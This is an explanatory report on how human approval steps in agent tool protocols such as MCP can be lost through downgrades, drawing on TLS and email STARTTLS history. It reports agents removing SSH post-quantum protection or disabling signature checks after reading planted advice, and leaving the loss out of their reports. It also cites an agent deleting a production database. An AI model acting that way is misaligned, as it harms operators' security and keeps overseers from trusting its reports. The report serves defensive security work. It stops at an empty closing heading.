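# Downgrade attacks on human approval steps in agent tool protocols

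## What a downgrade is and where human approval sits in agent tool protocols

An AI agent is a language model that can query databases, edit files or send messages by calling tools, which are functions that other programs provide. Some calls include an approval step, where they wait for a person to accept or refuse them. Whether this step takes place can depend on which features the programs involved support, because the program that needs to ask the user may have no screen of its own. A downgrade occurs when the programs end up with a weaker arrangement than both could have used, or than one side's policy required. A downgrade attack is a downgrade that an adversary causes on purpose. The best-studied cases involve the protocols that encrypt web and email traffic, but agent protocols also let programs negotiate which features to use, including the means of asking the user a question.

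### One call to delete a database

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to clear out an old project, and the model selects the project's database for deletion. The assistant reaches the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools and data. By May 2026, MCP was the de facto standard for communication among AI services, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

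In the Model Context Protocol, the host is the application the user runs, here the coding assistant. The server is the program that offers tools, here one that manages databases. Each client is a part of the host that connects to exactly one server. The host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's decisions.

The client has already fetched the server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model picks a tool from that list, say `delete_database`, and fills in the database's name. At this point the deletion is only text inside the host. The host passes it to the client, which sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The server deletes the database, and the result returns to the model through the client and host.

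A person can intervene at two points on this path. One is in the host, which shows the developer the tool's name and arguments and waits for approval before the client sends anything. The host doesn't involve or notify the server in this step. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients SHOULD prompt for confirmation on sensitive operations and show the tool's inputs before sending the call. However, the host has only the server's description of the tool and the arguments the model wrote, which may not show whether `project_old` is an empty test database or the one with live customer records.

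The server is better placed to find that out, and it can send a question back during the call. Instead of deleting, it returns a result of type `input_required` with a question for the user. The client shows the question, collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. MCP's name for this kind of question is elicitation. In the announcement of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave "a query that would delete data" as one of the things its tools could now confirm with the user. If the client cannot show the question, the server has no other way to ask the developer during the call.

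Host prompts are common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. But users can turn these prompts off, and some do. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports used in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), and without it users often faced hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports can't show how common automatic approval is overall, but they do show that a server can't safely assume someone looked at a call before it arrived. If the user has turned off the host's prompts, the server's prompt may be the only one left. Frequent prompts tire users, which is a reason for servers to reserve theirs for rare and destructive calls.

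In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. The agent's permissions were too broad from the start, so it could do this damage without any negotiation failing. A downgrade is one way to lose an approval step, which is itself only one of several safeguards.

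### SHOULD, MUST and "must"

MCP recommends an approval step for tool calls but does not require one. The November 2024 version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) says that a person who can refuse tool calls "SHOULD always be" present, and the July 2026 version keeps the sentence word for word.

The capitalized words have technical meanings, which MCP takes from *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), a document that defines them for internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a rule that implementers may ignore in particular circumstances if they have a valid reason and have understood and weighed the consequences. MAY marks something optional. A host that sends the deletion without asking anyone can therefore still conform to MCP if its developers had such a reason. The host's conformance does not guarantee to the server that a person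 saw the call, and none of the call's required fields records whether anyone did.

One sentence on the overview page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification looks stricter: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." But this "must" is in lower case, and *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) established that only the capitalised words carry the special meanings defined in RFC 2119. MCP's maintainers state the same rule at the top of their page. The sentence is therefore best read as a principle for designers, without the defined force of a MUST.

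The maintainers also concede there that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", which the NSA quotes under the heading "Poor approval workflows". The agency adds that some implementations do not support codifying approvals. It warns that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new request for consent.

There is a fair argument for making human approval a MUST. Bradner reserved the word for rules that programs need in order to work together or that limit potentially harmful behaviour, and deleting a database can plainly cause harm. But Bradner also warned against using it to impose a particular method on implementers where interoperation does not need it, and a strict rule would put every unattended job, such as a nightly clean-up, outside the standard. The rule would probably also achieve less than intended,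 because the server would still receive only the call, not evidence that a person had approved it.

MCP does use "MUST" for questions that the server itself asks, but to restrict them. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* states that servers MUST NOT send questions in a mode that the client does not support. A server that wants confirmation for the deletion therefore has to know which modes the client supports, and has to do something else if the client supports none.

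### Negotiation, fallback and failure

The server learns what the client supports through capability negotiation. Since the July 2026 version, every request carries the protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records the removal of the opening handshake that settled both in older versions. A client may also request the server's capabilities before doing anything else. Each side writes its own list, and the terms below describe what can happen as a result.

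| Term | Meaning | In the database call |
|---|---|---|
| Capability negotiation | The exchange in which two programs state which versions and optional features they support | The client's request includes an entry for showing the user a server's question. |
| Fallback | What a program does when its preferred version or feature is unavailable | The client has no such entry, so the server runs whatever its developers wrote for that case. |
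| Downgrade | Ending up with a weaker version or mode than both sides could have used, or than one side's policy required | Client and server both support the question, yet the deletion goes through without it. |
| Fail open | To carry on with the action when a check cannot be made | The server cannot ask, and deletes the database. |
| Fail closed | To refuse the action when a check cannot be made | The server cannot ask, and returns an error; the database stays. |

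This report uses a wider definition of a downgrade than the usual ones. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes a typical downgrade attack as one in which an adversary on the network interferes with messages so that two parties operate in a weaker mode than they prefer and support. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *Selection of Less-Secure Algorithm During Negotiation ('Algorithm Downgrade')* covers a negotiation that fails to select the strongest algorithm available to both parties, even without an adversary.

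Both definitions measure a downgrade against the best option the two sides share, which works well for encryption algorithms but less well for approval. Suppose a company's policy is that its server deletes a database only after a person confirms, and a client connects that has no way to show the confirmation request. The best option the two programs share is then deletion without confirmation. The negotiation passes MITRE's test, but the company has lost the check it wanted. If we also measure against one side's policy, this case counts as a downgrade. It then matters whether that side wrote its policy as a condition of the action or only as a preference.

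Protocol design conventions, however, favor continuing when an optional feature is missing. Under Bradner's definition of MAY, a program without an optional feature must still be prepared to work with one that has it, "though perhaps with reduced functionality". This is sensible for a progress bar, but when the missing feature is the request for the user's approval, the approval step is lost. A server whose developers follow the same convention here will fail open, even though no one chose that outcome.

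MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* classifies failing open as a weakness in which a product responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. The entry attributes this to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down. Failing closed does raise those costs, because it also blocks legitimate requests. A developer who wants the old database deleted, but whose client cannot show the approval question, gets an error and has to find another client or another route. After enough such errors, people look for a setting that turns the check off. The July 2026 version of MCP defines separate errors for a missing client capability that the server requires and for an unsupported protocol version, so a server can tell the client why it refused.

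### Three causes of a lost approval step

A client that cannot ask the user looks the same to the server whatever the reason, because the request arrives without the entry for questions. At least three different sequences of events can lead to such a request, or to a call that goes through without a person's approval.

- Tampering: an adversary between client and server alters the negotiation. The client listed the feature, and the server received a list without it.
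- Misstatement: a party gives a false account of what it supports. A client might leave out a feature it has. It might also list the feature and then return an acceptance that no person gave, in which case the server sees a normal approval.
- A missing feature: the client truthfully reports that it cannot put questions to a user, perhaps because it is a simple command-line program or runs where nobody is watching.

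Different defences could help against each of the three causes. Protecting messages in transit can help against tampering, but not against a false statement from the client itself, which would still arrive intact. To guard against misstatement, the server needs some evidence about the client or a way to reach the person without going through it. When a feature is missing, there may be no adversary and nothing to detect, so the server can only decide what to do next. Later sections test which defences work against which causes. A user turning off the host's prompts does not fit any of the three causes, because the user made a choice and the programs negotiated nothing.

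### What TLS does

Tampering has its longest record in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic and, where the parties use it, email in transit. TLS encrypts a connection so that others on the network cannot read it. It also authenticates the server to the client, but usually not the client to the server. Each connection opens with a handshake, which Alashwali and Rasmussen describe in simplified form for version 1.2. The client sends a random number and a list of ciphersuites, which are sets of algorithms it is willing to use. The server selects one and sends its certificate, which ties a public key to the server's name, along with fresh key material that it has signed. The client replies with its own key material, and both sides compute the same secret keys from these values. They then exchange a check value over the handshake messages, so that any alteration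 should show up as a mismatch.

MCP relies on TLS to protect connections across a network. The NSA points out that MCP cannot enforce or verify encryption and does not check message integrity, so a list of client capabilities is only as safe from alteration as the connection that carries it. At the start of each TLS connection, the two sides must agree on a version and a ciphersuite before they share any keys, so the first messages, which determine how strong the protection will be, are sent unprotected.

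## TLS: version rollback, browser fallback and the defences that followed

TLS grew out of the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which Netscape designed for its browser in the 1990s. In SSL 2.0 the client and server sent each other their lists of ciphersuites unencrypted, the client picked one that both supported, and neither side checked afterwards that the lists had arrived unaltered. An attacker on the network could therefore delete the strong entries, and the two sides would settle on a weak cipher although both preferred a better one. The lists usually included weak ciphers because US export law had led vendors to ship "export-grade" ones, with keys of at most 40 bits for encryption and 512 bits for public-key operations.

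### What SSL 3.0 checked and what it missed

TLS still uses the handshake check that SSL 3.0 introduced. Client and server each send a "finished" message containing a message authentication code (MAC) computed over the handshake messages. The MAC's key is the master secret, which the two sides have just established and also use to derive their encryption keys, so only someone who holds that secret can produce a valid MAC. The design fails closed, because a mismatch ends the connection and neither side is supposed to accept application data before the check succeeds.

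In *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 Protocol*, Wagner and Schneier (1996) judged the new version a valuable step that still had "a few technical wrinkles to iron out". Their April 1997 revision describes several ways to bypass the finished-message check.

An adversary could avoid SSL 3.0 altogether by rewriting a client's opening message to look like an SSL 2.0 one, since servers would go on accepting SSL 2.0 for some time. The connection would then use SSL 2.0, which had no finished check to expose the change. Paul Kocher, one of SSL 3.0's designers, had devised a countermeasure. In SSL 2.0, the client encrypts a secret with the server's RSA public key and fills the rest of the block with random padding. Clients that also supported SSL 3.0 would put a fixed pattern in that padding, and a server that supported SSL 3.0 would refuse any SSL 2.0 connection containing the pattern. The adversary could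 not remove the pattern because it was encrypted. Wagner and Schneier thought this worked, but only because SSL 2.0 supported no key exchange other than RSA, and they had little confidence in it when a client resumed an earlier session.

Another gap was that the server signed its short-lived key parameters but not the field that named the type of key exchange. An adversary who altered the negotiation could get the client to read one kind of signed key as another, recover the secret and then forge the finished messages. Whether this worked depended on the implementation, and Netscape's reference code would have blocked it. However, the beta version of that code didn't require the message that switches encryption on, and the finished check didn't cover that message. A connection that used authentication without encryption could therefore lose its authentication.

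Wagner and Schneier drew from such cases the design rule that a protocol should "authenticate what was meant, not what was said". Signing a number does little if the adversary can still choose how the recipient interprets the number. TLS 1.2 still broke this rule nearly two decades later.

### Keys that the adversary helped to choose

The finished check depends on the negotiation it is meant to protect. Its key is the master secret, which comes from the key exchange, and the negotiation determines how strong that exchange is. If an adversary can weaken the negotiation enough to recover the master secret before the finished messages are due, they can compute correct MACs for both sides. Each side then receives a check value that matches its own view of the handshake.

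Logjam turned this into a practical attack in 2015. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which client and server use a common prime *p* and a number *g*. The server picks a secret *y* and sends g^y mod p, the client picks a secret *x* and sends g^x mod p, and both can then compute g^(xy) mod p. An eavesdropper has to recover *x* or *y* from the public values, which is the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody knows how to do this in a useful time for a well-chosen large prime, but a 512-bit prime is too small to prevent it.

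In Logjam, the adversary changes the client's offer so that the server picks an export-grade exchange with a 512-bit prime, then changes the server's answer so that the client sees an ordinary exchange. The server signs the prime and its public value, but in TLS up to version 1.2 the signature doesn't cover the chosen ciphersuite, so it is valid for either exchange. Only the Finished check could still reveal the changes, but the adversary has the session key by the time that check takes place.

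The speed came from doing most of the computation in advance. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues needed a week of computation for a given 512-bit group (the setting that the prime defines). After that, they could compute any discrete logarithm in the group in about a minute. They report that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same group, so one week's computation exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular HTTPS sites. Browser makers responded by rejecting short groups.

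In this account, the attack works even if the client does not support export-grade ciphers, as long as the server does and the client accepts whatever prime it receives. Servers also keep supporting old options long after anyone needs them. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) cites scans in which about a quarter of web servers still supported export-grade ciphersuites, which had been obsolete since 2000, and a tenth still supported SSL 2.0.

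### The browser's second attempt

TLS version negotiation was sound as specified. The client announces the highest version it supports, the server answers with the highest version both share, and the finished check covers the exchange. But some servers violated the specification by dropping the connection when a client announced a version newer than they supported, instead of answering with an older one. Browsers that supported the newest TLS therefore looked broken to users on those sites.

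Browser developers worked around this by having the browser retry. If a handshake failed, the browser opened a new connection and announced a lower version as its highest, going down as far as SSL 3.0 if necessary. Each attempt is a separate connection with its own handshake, and the finished check compares only what both sides saw in that handshake. On the last attempt, both sides saw the client offer SSL 3.0 and the server accept it, so the check passes even though the client had offered a higher version a moment before. An adversary can therefore force a downgrade by making the first few connections fail, without altering any message or breaking any key.

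*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed how an attacker could exploit this fallback. SSL 3.0 was by then eighteen years old, and almost every client and server also supported TLS. They would normally use the newest version they shared, because the handshake authenticates the choice of version. But an attacker could use the fallback to bring them back to SSL 3.0 and then exploit a flaw in how it encrypts data. In ImperialViolet's *POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), published the day the attack became public, Google engineer Adam Langley explains that the flaw arises because SSL authenticates data before encrypting it, when it should do the reverse. An attacker on the network could recover targeted parts of a connection, usually cookies, and a login cookie is often as good as a password.

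POODLE relied on a fallback that client developers had added outside TLS version negotiation, not on a flaw in the negotiation's design. Clients treated every failed connection as evidence of an old server and retried with an earlier version. These retries failed open, because a client that couldn't establish that the server supported TLS went on to use SSL 3.0. Agent protocols with several versions in use, including MCP, face the same problem, because their clients also need a rule for what to try when a server doesn't answer as expected.

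### A signal that marks a retry

One remedy was to let the client tell the server that a connection is a retry. Moeller and Langley (2015) standardised this in RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*. The client adds a special value, `TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV`, to its list of ciphersuites. The value does not stand for any set of algorithms, and a server can never select it. Older servers remain compatible because they skip ciphersuites they don't recognise.

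A server that implements RFC 7507 follows two rules:

- If the value is present and the server supports a higher version than the one the client announced, the server MUST end the handshake with a fatal `inappropriate_fallback` alert. If it doesn't support the announced version at all, it may send the usual alert for an unsupported version instead.
- Otherwise, the server continues the handshake as usual. This covers clients that did not send the value, and retries that already match or exceed the server's highest version.

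Suppose a client supports TLS 1.2, its first attempt fails, and it retries with TLS 1.1 and the signal. A server that supports TLS 1.2 refuses the connection because both sides support a higher version than the one requested. A server whose highest version is TLS 1.1 continues because the fallback was justified. Without the signal, neither the client nor the server could tell whether a fallback was justified.

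A client that announces a version below its highest supported version SHOULD include the signal. The client MUST NOT include it when announcing its highest supported version, or when resuming an earlier session at the version that session used. A version that the user or operator has switched off does not count as supported, so deliberately disabling it does not trigger the signal. Moeller and Langley also allow a client to omit the signal while a new version is being introduced, since connecting at the previous version may be better than not connecting. They strongly recommend including the signal in any fallback to SSL 3.0, whose weaknesses software workarounds could not fix.

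They also point out that an alert does not prove an attack, since a network glitch can also make a handshake fail and cause the client to fall back to a weaker version. In either case, they say, the server should refuse the weaker connection, and a client that uses retries to get past glitches should try again with its highest version. Neither side has to work out why the first attempt failed. An approval step could follow the same logic, since a server that cannot reach the user rarely knows whether the cause is an adversary or a bad connection.

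The signal travels in the client's opening message, where an adversary could delete it, and it relies on the older version's Finished check to reveal the deletion. An adversary who can break that version's keys in time, as in Logjam, can defeat both the check and the signal. The signal can also disrupt connections to a partly upgraded group of servers, where one machine fails on a new version and another refuses the retry. Moeller and Langley advise operators to install the new software on every server before turning on the new version. They also say that the signal is no substitute for servers that negotiate versions properly.

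### The signature and the marker in TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2018, removes this circularity by having the server sign the whole handshake so far, including the client's offer and the server's choice, with its long-term key. An adversary who edits the client's list would have to forge this signature. Recovering a weak Diffie-Hellman secret would no longer help, because the strength of the signing key does not depend on which key exchange the two sides picked.

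This protects a connection only if it uses TLS 1.3. Bhargavan and colleagues studied Draft 10 of the standard and found three downgrades still possible. An adversary could change the offered version to TLS 1.2 and exploit its weaknesses, or force a browser-style fallback to TLS 1.2. The third was possible when a server asked the client to start over with a different Diffie-Hellman group. The running hash of the handshake also restarted, so the signature didn't cover the client's first offer.

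Together with the working group, they designed two fixes that went into Draft 11. The hash now continues across such a restart. To reveal a version downgrade, the server puts a marker in the random value it sends in every handshake, even when it agrees to an older version. In the draft, the marker was the server's highest supported version. In the final standard, it is a fixed string in the last eight bytes, and a client that asked for TLS 1.3 must abort the handshake if it finds that string in the server's answer.

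TLS 1.2 servers already sign their random value during a Diffie-Hellman exchange, so an adversary can't remove the marker from it without invalidating the signature. An older client treats the marker's eight bytes as random. Kocher's idea from SSL 2.0 likewise indicated the newer version in a field that old software treats as random and the adversary cannot edit. Like Kocher's pattern, which needed RSA encryption, the marker works only with some key exchanges. The server must sign the exchange, so the marker does not protect older connections that use plain RSA encryption to transport the secret.

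### Retiring old versions and keeping servers tolerant

A downgrade to a version that neither side supports is impossible. The IETF withdrew SSL 3.0 in 2015, and in March 2021 RFC 8996 withdrew TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and prohibited clients and servers from negotiating them. It also made RFC 7507 obsolete. Withdrawal is the bluntest of these defences and depends least on cryptographic detail, but a device that supports only TLS 1.0 can't connect to a server that follows the rule, so its owner has to replace it or do without. The IETF waited about thirteen years after TLS 1.2 appeared before withdrawing TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

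Another measure deals with the servers that caused the browser fallback. By the time of TLS 1.3, enough of them failed on an unfamiliar version number that its designers had clients announce TLS 1.2 in the old field and list the real versions in an extension. To stop the problem from recurring, David Benjamin of Google proposed GREASE ("Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility"), which became RFC 8701 in 2020. It reserves meaningless values for ciphersuites, extensions, groups and versions, and clients insert some of them at random in their opening messages. Servers are supposed to ignore values they don't recognise, so one that rejects them fails while its developers are still testing it, rather than years later when a new version appears.

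GREASE removes the reason for falling back, because client developers who can rely on servers to tolerate new values don't need to retry with old ones. It does not detect or stop an adversary. MCP's designers could use something similar for optional capabilities, since it is otherwise hard to tell whether a capability is absent or the software handles it badly.

### A definition of downgrade security

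Bhargavan and colleagues define downgrade security for protocols in general, using two functions. Nego takes the two sides' configurations and returns the mode they would agree on if nobody interfered. A mode includes the version, the algorithms and the identities involved. DP, the downgrade-protection predicate, specifies which pairs of configurations the protocol is meant to protect. A protocol is downgrade secure if two sides whose configurations satisfy DP can end up only in the mode that Nego returns, even with an active adversary between them.

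In symbols, let π be one side's session, with role r (client or server), configuration π.cfg and negotiated mode π.mode. A partner π′ is a session in the opposite role that has the same unique identifier, for example the same pair of random values. Session π is *downgraded* when it completes and has a partner π′ such that

DP(π.cfg, π′.cfg) holds and π.mode ≠ Negoᵣ(π.cfg, π′.cfg).

The adversary's advantage is the probability that at least one session is downgraded, and a protocol is secure when every feasible adversary's advantage is very small. The full definition also lets the analyst require partners to agree on certain values once both have set them.

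Logjam fits this definition. The client supports strong groups and the server supports both strong and export-grade ones, so Nego returns a strong group, but the session completes with a 512-bit one. TLS 1.2 is therefore not downgrade secure for this pair. It is downgrade secure only for a narrow DP, roughly one in which both sides have disabled every weak option. SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, does much better when both sides authenticate with public keys. Both sides then sign all the messages that determine the mode, so protection depends on a side's own settings and on honest keys, even if the other side supports weak options.

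For TLS 1.3 with the fixes, Bhargavan and colleagues bound the adversary's advantage by the sum of three probabilities: that two servers pick the same random value, that a hash function collides, and that a signature is forged. With *n* sessions and 192 random bits, the first is at most n²/2^193, or about one in 10^34 for a trillion sessions. No term depends on the strength of the Diffie-Hellman group, because the check no longer relies on negotiated keys.

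They also found the flaw in ZRTP, a protocol for encrypting voice calls that relies on people to detect an interceptor. The two callers read a short string aloud and check that it matches. The string depends on most of the handshake but not on the version negotiation, so an adversary can push both callers to an older version and the strings still match. The callers follow the protocol correctly but confirm a weakened connection. A confirmation prompt for a tool call has the same limitation, since the user's answer covers only what the prompt shows.

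For approval steps, the definition is most useful against tampering. It takes each side's configuration as given, so it doesn't address a client that misstates what it supports. If a client truthfully reports that it can't show an approval question, Nego returns a mode without one, unless the server's owner has configured the server to require confirmation. In that case Nego returns no mode, and a call that goes through anyway counts as a downgrade.

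### Fifteen attacks compared

In a less formal analysis, Alashwali and Rasmussen classified fifteen published attacks, from SSL 2.0 to Draft 10 of TLS 1.3, using four questions.

| Question | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attack downgrade? | Algorithm, version, or the whole TLS layer | Logjam: algorithm; POODLE: version; stripping encryption from email: layer |
| What weakness makes it possible? | Implementation, design, or trust model | A client that accepts an export-grade key it never asked for: implementation; SSL 2.0's unchecked list: design; one key shared between a modern and an SSL 2.0 server: trust model |
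| How does the adversary do it? | Modifying, dropping or injecting messages | Logjam: modifying; POODLE: dropping; a forged request to start over with another group: injecting |
| What damage results? | Broken or merely weakened security | Logjam: broken; a less preferred but still sound group: weakened |

Thirteen of the fifteen attacks broke security. That figure probably overstates the typical harm, because the sample consists of notable attacks and the taxonomy assigns the worst-case outcome to those that nobody had implemented. The third question is the most useful for approval steps. Integrity checks can expose messages that an adversary modifies or injects, but a dropped message leaves nothing to check, so the recipient has to decide in advance how to treat its absence.

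The taxonomy assumes an outsider on the network, so it doesn't cover cases where one side's configuration has become weaker before the handshake and nobody tampers with the handshake itself.

### Agents that edit the configuration

A study has now examined that case specifically. Many operators are moving to post-quantum key exchange, which should withstand a future quantum computer. Moving early matters because someone can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Operators usually combine the new method with a classical one, so that an attacker has to break both. They turn on this protection in a server configuration file, and AI agents increasingly edit those files.

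In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) tested whether text that an agent reads could lead it to remove a post-quantum hybrid from an SSH server's configuration. The agent had an ordinary task on the configuration, which began with the hybrid enabled. In one condition it retrieved a document containing plausible engineering advice against the hybrid, and in the other a neutral document of similar length and style. Han fixed the hypotheses and sample sizes in advance and scored only the resulting configuration, not the agent's account of its work. A downgrade meant a valid configuration that no longer offered the hybrid. On the real files, Han used SSH's own parser to check for this.

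In a simulated configuration, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 removed the protection in 40 of 40 runs after reading the advice and in 0 of 40 after reading the neutral document. With a real configuration file, it removed the protection in 20 of 20 runs after reading the advice. The advice was as effective in a tool description as in a document, which matters for MCP because the server's developer writes those descriptions. Without an adversary, agents given routine maintenance requests removed the protection in 5 of 180 runs, so carelessness explains little of the effect.

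The result varied widely by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 never removed the setting in 30 runs. But in a second experiment, the same model disabled the signature check in a software release script in 20 of 20 runs, so its resistance seems to have depended on the kind of request. An instruction that named the post-quantum setting as protected reduced GPT-5.1's count to 0 of 40, but a similar instruction did not prevent a harm it left out, which occurred in 23 of 40 runs. These counts show that the downgrade can happen reliably under test conditions. They do not measure how often it happens in practice, and Han gives no figure for that.

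The title refers to what happens afterwards. The server starts, its configuration is valid and clients connect. With a client from OpenSSH 9.6, a widely used version of SSH, nothing reports the loss. From version 10.1 the client prints a warning, but the command still reports success, so an automated test passes. A search for set phrases found no mention of the security consequence in any of 150 agent reports. Han treats that result cautiously because the search could miss other wordings and nobody has measured how many it missed.

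Han then asked whether a server's owner could catch the loss by connecting with a test client after each change. For SSH the answer is that no single client is enough. Two families of post-quantum algorithms are in use, ML-KEM and NTRU Prime, and among thirteen released clients some support only one family and some only the other. When a server that offers both drops one, the outcome depends on who connects:

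| Change on the server | OpenSSH 9.6 client | Client using Go's SSH library | OpenSSH 10.5 client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Post-quantum | Post-quantum | Post-quantum |
| ML-KEM removed | Post-quantum | Classical | Post-quantum |
| NTRU Prime removed | Classical | Post-quantum | Post-quantum |

The oldest client in the table detects one of the two losses, and the Go client detects the other. The newest client, which an operator would most naturally choose for the test, detects neither because it supports both families and falls back to whichever remains. Han's argument covers any client that could exist among the kinds surveyed, but only for SSH. Testing with one client of each limited kind catches both losses. This is not always enough, because on web servers a change in the order of preference can produce different results for two clients with identical capabilities.

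Protection depends on both programs, so inspecting only one cannot establish it. The same applies to a server that requests the user's approval before it deletes a database. Its developers may test it with a client that displays the request and see the approval step work every time, but that test doesn't show what the server does when a client has no way to ask the user.

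## Email: STARTTLS stripping and policies that require encryption

Mail software similarly has to decide what to do when the other side doesn't offer encryption. Most mail servers send the message anyway. The Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) carries a message from the user's mail program to the provider's server, and from there to the recipient's server. IMAP and POP3 let mail programs fetch messages. All three protocols are older than TLS and originally sent everything as plain text. STARTTLS is a command that switches such a connection to TLS after it has begun.

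### How a mail connection becomes encrypted

Hoffman (2002), in *SMTP Service Extension for Secure SMTP over Transport Layer Security*, defines the exchange for SMTP:

1. The client connects, and the server greets it.
2. The client sends `EHLO` with its own name. The server answers with a list of the extensions it supports, one per line. If it can currently use TLS, one line reads `STARTTLS`.
3. The client sends the command `STARTTLS`. The server answers with a code that means either "go ahead" or "not available for now".
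4. The two sides carry out a TLS handshake, discard what they had learned from each other before it, and begin again with a new `EHLO`.

Discarding the plain-text list in step 4 keeps an altered list from affecting the encrypted session, but only if a handshake takes place. In STARTTLS stripping, someone on the network deletes the `STARTTLS` line in step 2, so the client never asks for TLS and there is no finished check to expose the change.

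No client software can detect the deletion from the connection alone, because the client receives the same list whether the server doesn't support TLS, its administrator hasn't turned TLS on, or an attacker has removed the `STARTTLS` line.

Hoffman described this attack in the STARTTLS specification. Under its rules, clients and servers MUST offer a setting that requires TLS with selected hosts, and they MAY remember which peers have used TLS and warn if a later session doesn't. But a public mail server MUST NOT require STARTTLS before accepting mail for its own users, because it would then be unable to receive mail from senders without TLS. When TLS fails, the sending side can continue in plain text, try again later or return the message, depending on local policy.

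### The 2015 scan

In *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues looked for stripping across the public internet in April 2015. They sent `STARTTLS` to every mail server they could reach and read the error messages, because some servers quote a command they don't recognise. A server that quoted `STARTTLS` had received the command but didn't support it. If the server quoted `XXXXXXXX` instead, something on the way had overwritten the command.

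About 4.2 million servers failed to complete a TLS handshake, and 14% of them quoted the command they had received. Of these, 5,756 showed signs of tampering. The researchers then found similar alterations in the lists of extensions from another 35,649 servers, for a total of 41,405 in more than 190 countries.

To estimate how much mail this affected, they checked the servers' addresses against a week of Gmail's records. In Tunisia, 96% of the mail sent to Gmail came from affected addresses. The share was between 20% and 26% in Iraq, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda and Lesotho, and just under 4% in Denmark. The worldwide share was small. These figures cover one week in 2015 and do not show the state of those countries' networks today.

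Much of the tampering probably came from security products. The row of Xs matches an advertised feature of Cisco firewalls, which overwrote the command so that they could inspect passing mail. Durumeric and colleagues could not attribute every case to Cisco, and they note that many of these devices may have been installed for legitimate filtering. Cisco's documentation did not discuss the drawbacks, so administrators may not have known that the setting sent their users' mail across the internet in plain text.

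The total is a minimum, because the scan could only find devices that left a trace by overwriting the command. A device that deleted the line would have made the server look, to the researchers and to any client, as if it had never supported TLS. Stripping worked so widely because the sending software allowed it. All five of the most popular mail server programs, which the team also tested, sent messages in plain text when STARTTLS was unavailable.

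### Mail programs and automatic setup

A downgrade does more damage between a user's mail program and the provider, because this connection carries the password to the whole mailbox. *Why TLS is better without STARTTLS* (Poddebniak, Ising et al., 2021) reports more than 40 flaws from tests of 28 mail programs and 23 servers. The researchers set each mail program to its strictest STARTTLS option, which in effect required encryption, but an attacker on the network could still force 15 of the 28 to use plain text and read data such as sent messages and drafts. Basic stripping was enough for ten of those 15. Only three of the 28 programs had no flaw specific to STARTTLS.

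Other flaws came from the switch from plain text to TLS. Some software kept data from the plain-text phase and later treated it as if it had arrived encrypted. Hoffman's rule about discarding was meant to prevent this. Ten years after one such flaw was first published, an internet-wide scan found it in about 320,000 mail services, 2% of those scanned.

Poddebniak and colleagues also suggest that clients defend against stripping by sending `STARTTLS` without first checking the server's list of capabilities, as six of the programs they tested already did. Altering the list has no effect on a client that ignores it, but the client must also stop if it receives a refusal, since an attacker can forge one.

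Tang, Tu and colleagues, in *A Multifaceted Study on the Use of TLS and Auto-detect*, published a wider test in 2025, covering 49 mail programs on four operating systems. They point out that "STARTTLS" in a settings menu can mean two things. Some programs fall back to plain text when TLS fails, and others stop. The standards don't clearly say which is right. The difference depends on the attacker:

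- Against someone who only listens, both versions are as good as TLS from the start of the connection, and all three are better than plain text.
- Against someone who can alter traffic, the version that stops is as good as TLS from the start. The version that falls back is no better than plain text.

When the researchers entered the settings by hand, an attacker could downgrade 8 of the 49 programs. The results were worse with automatic detection, in which the program tries different ports and encryption options until one works. Of the 30 programs that offered it, 14 ended up with weaker security than they could have had. Six of the 14 did so only when an attacker altered traffic. The other eight could expose the user's password to anyone listening, and some of these chose plain text without checking whether the server supported encryption. Automatic detection resembles the browser fallback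 that POODLE exploited, but email has no equivalent of the TLS fallback signal.

Some servers tell clients that they won't accept a login before TLS has started. This doesn't always protect the password, because 11 of the 29 programs that allowed unencrypted connections sent it with their first SMTP login command, before the server could refuse. Refusal works better against a tool call that deletes a database, because the harm occurs only if the server carries out the call.

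Tang and colleagues also collected 1,102 setup guides that universities and other academic institutions had written for their own mail servers, and analysed the 810 whose servers they could still reach. About a fifth told users to rely on automatic detection, and none of those explained what to do if a warning appeared. Twelve guides told users to connect without encryption, although all of their servers supported STARTTLS. Another 52 gave only STARTTLS settings, although all of their servers also supported TLS from the start. In these cases, the mail client and server could have used a more secure setup, but the instructions specified a weaker one.

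### When some protection is better than none

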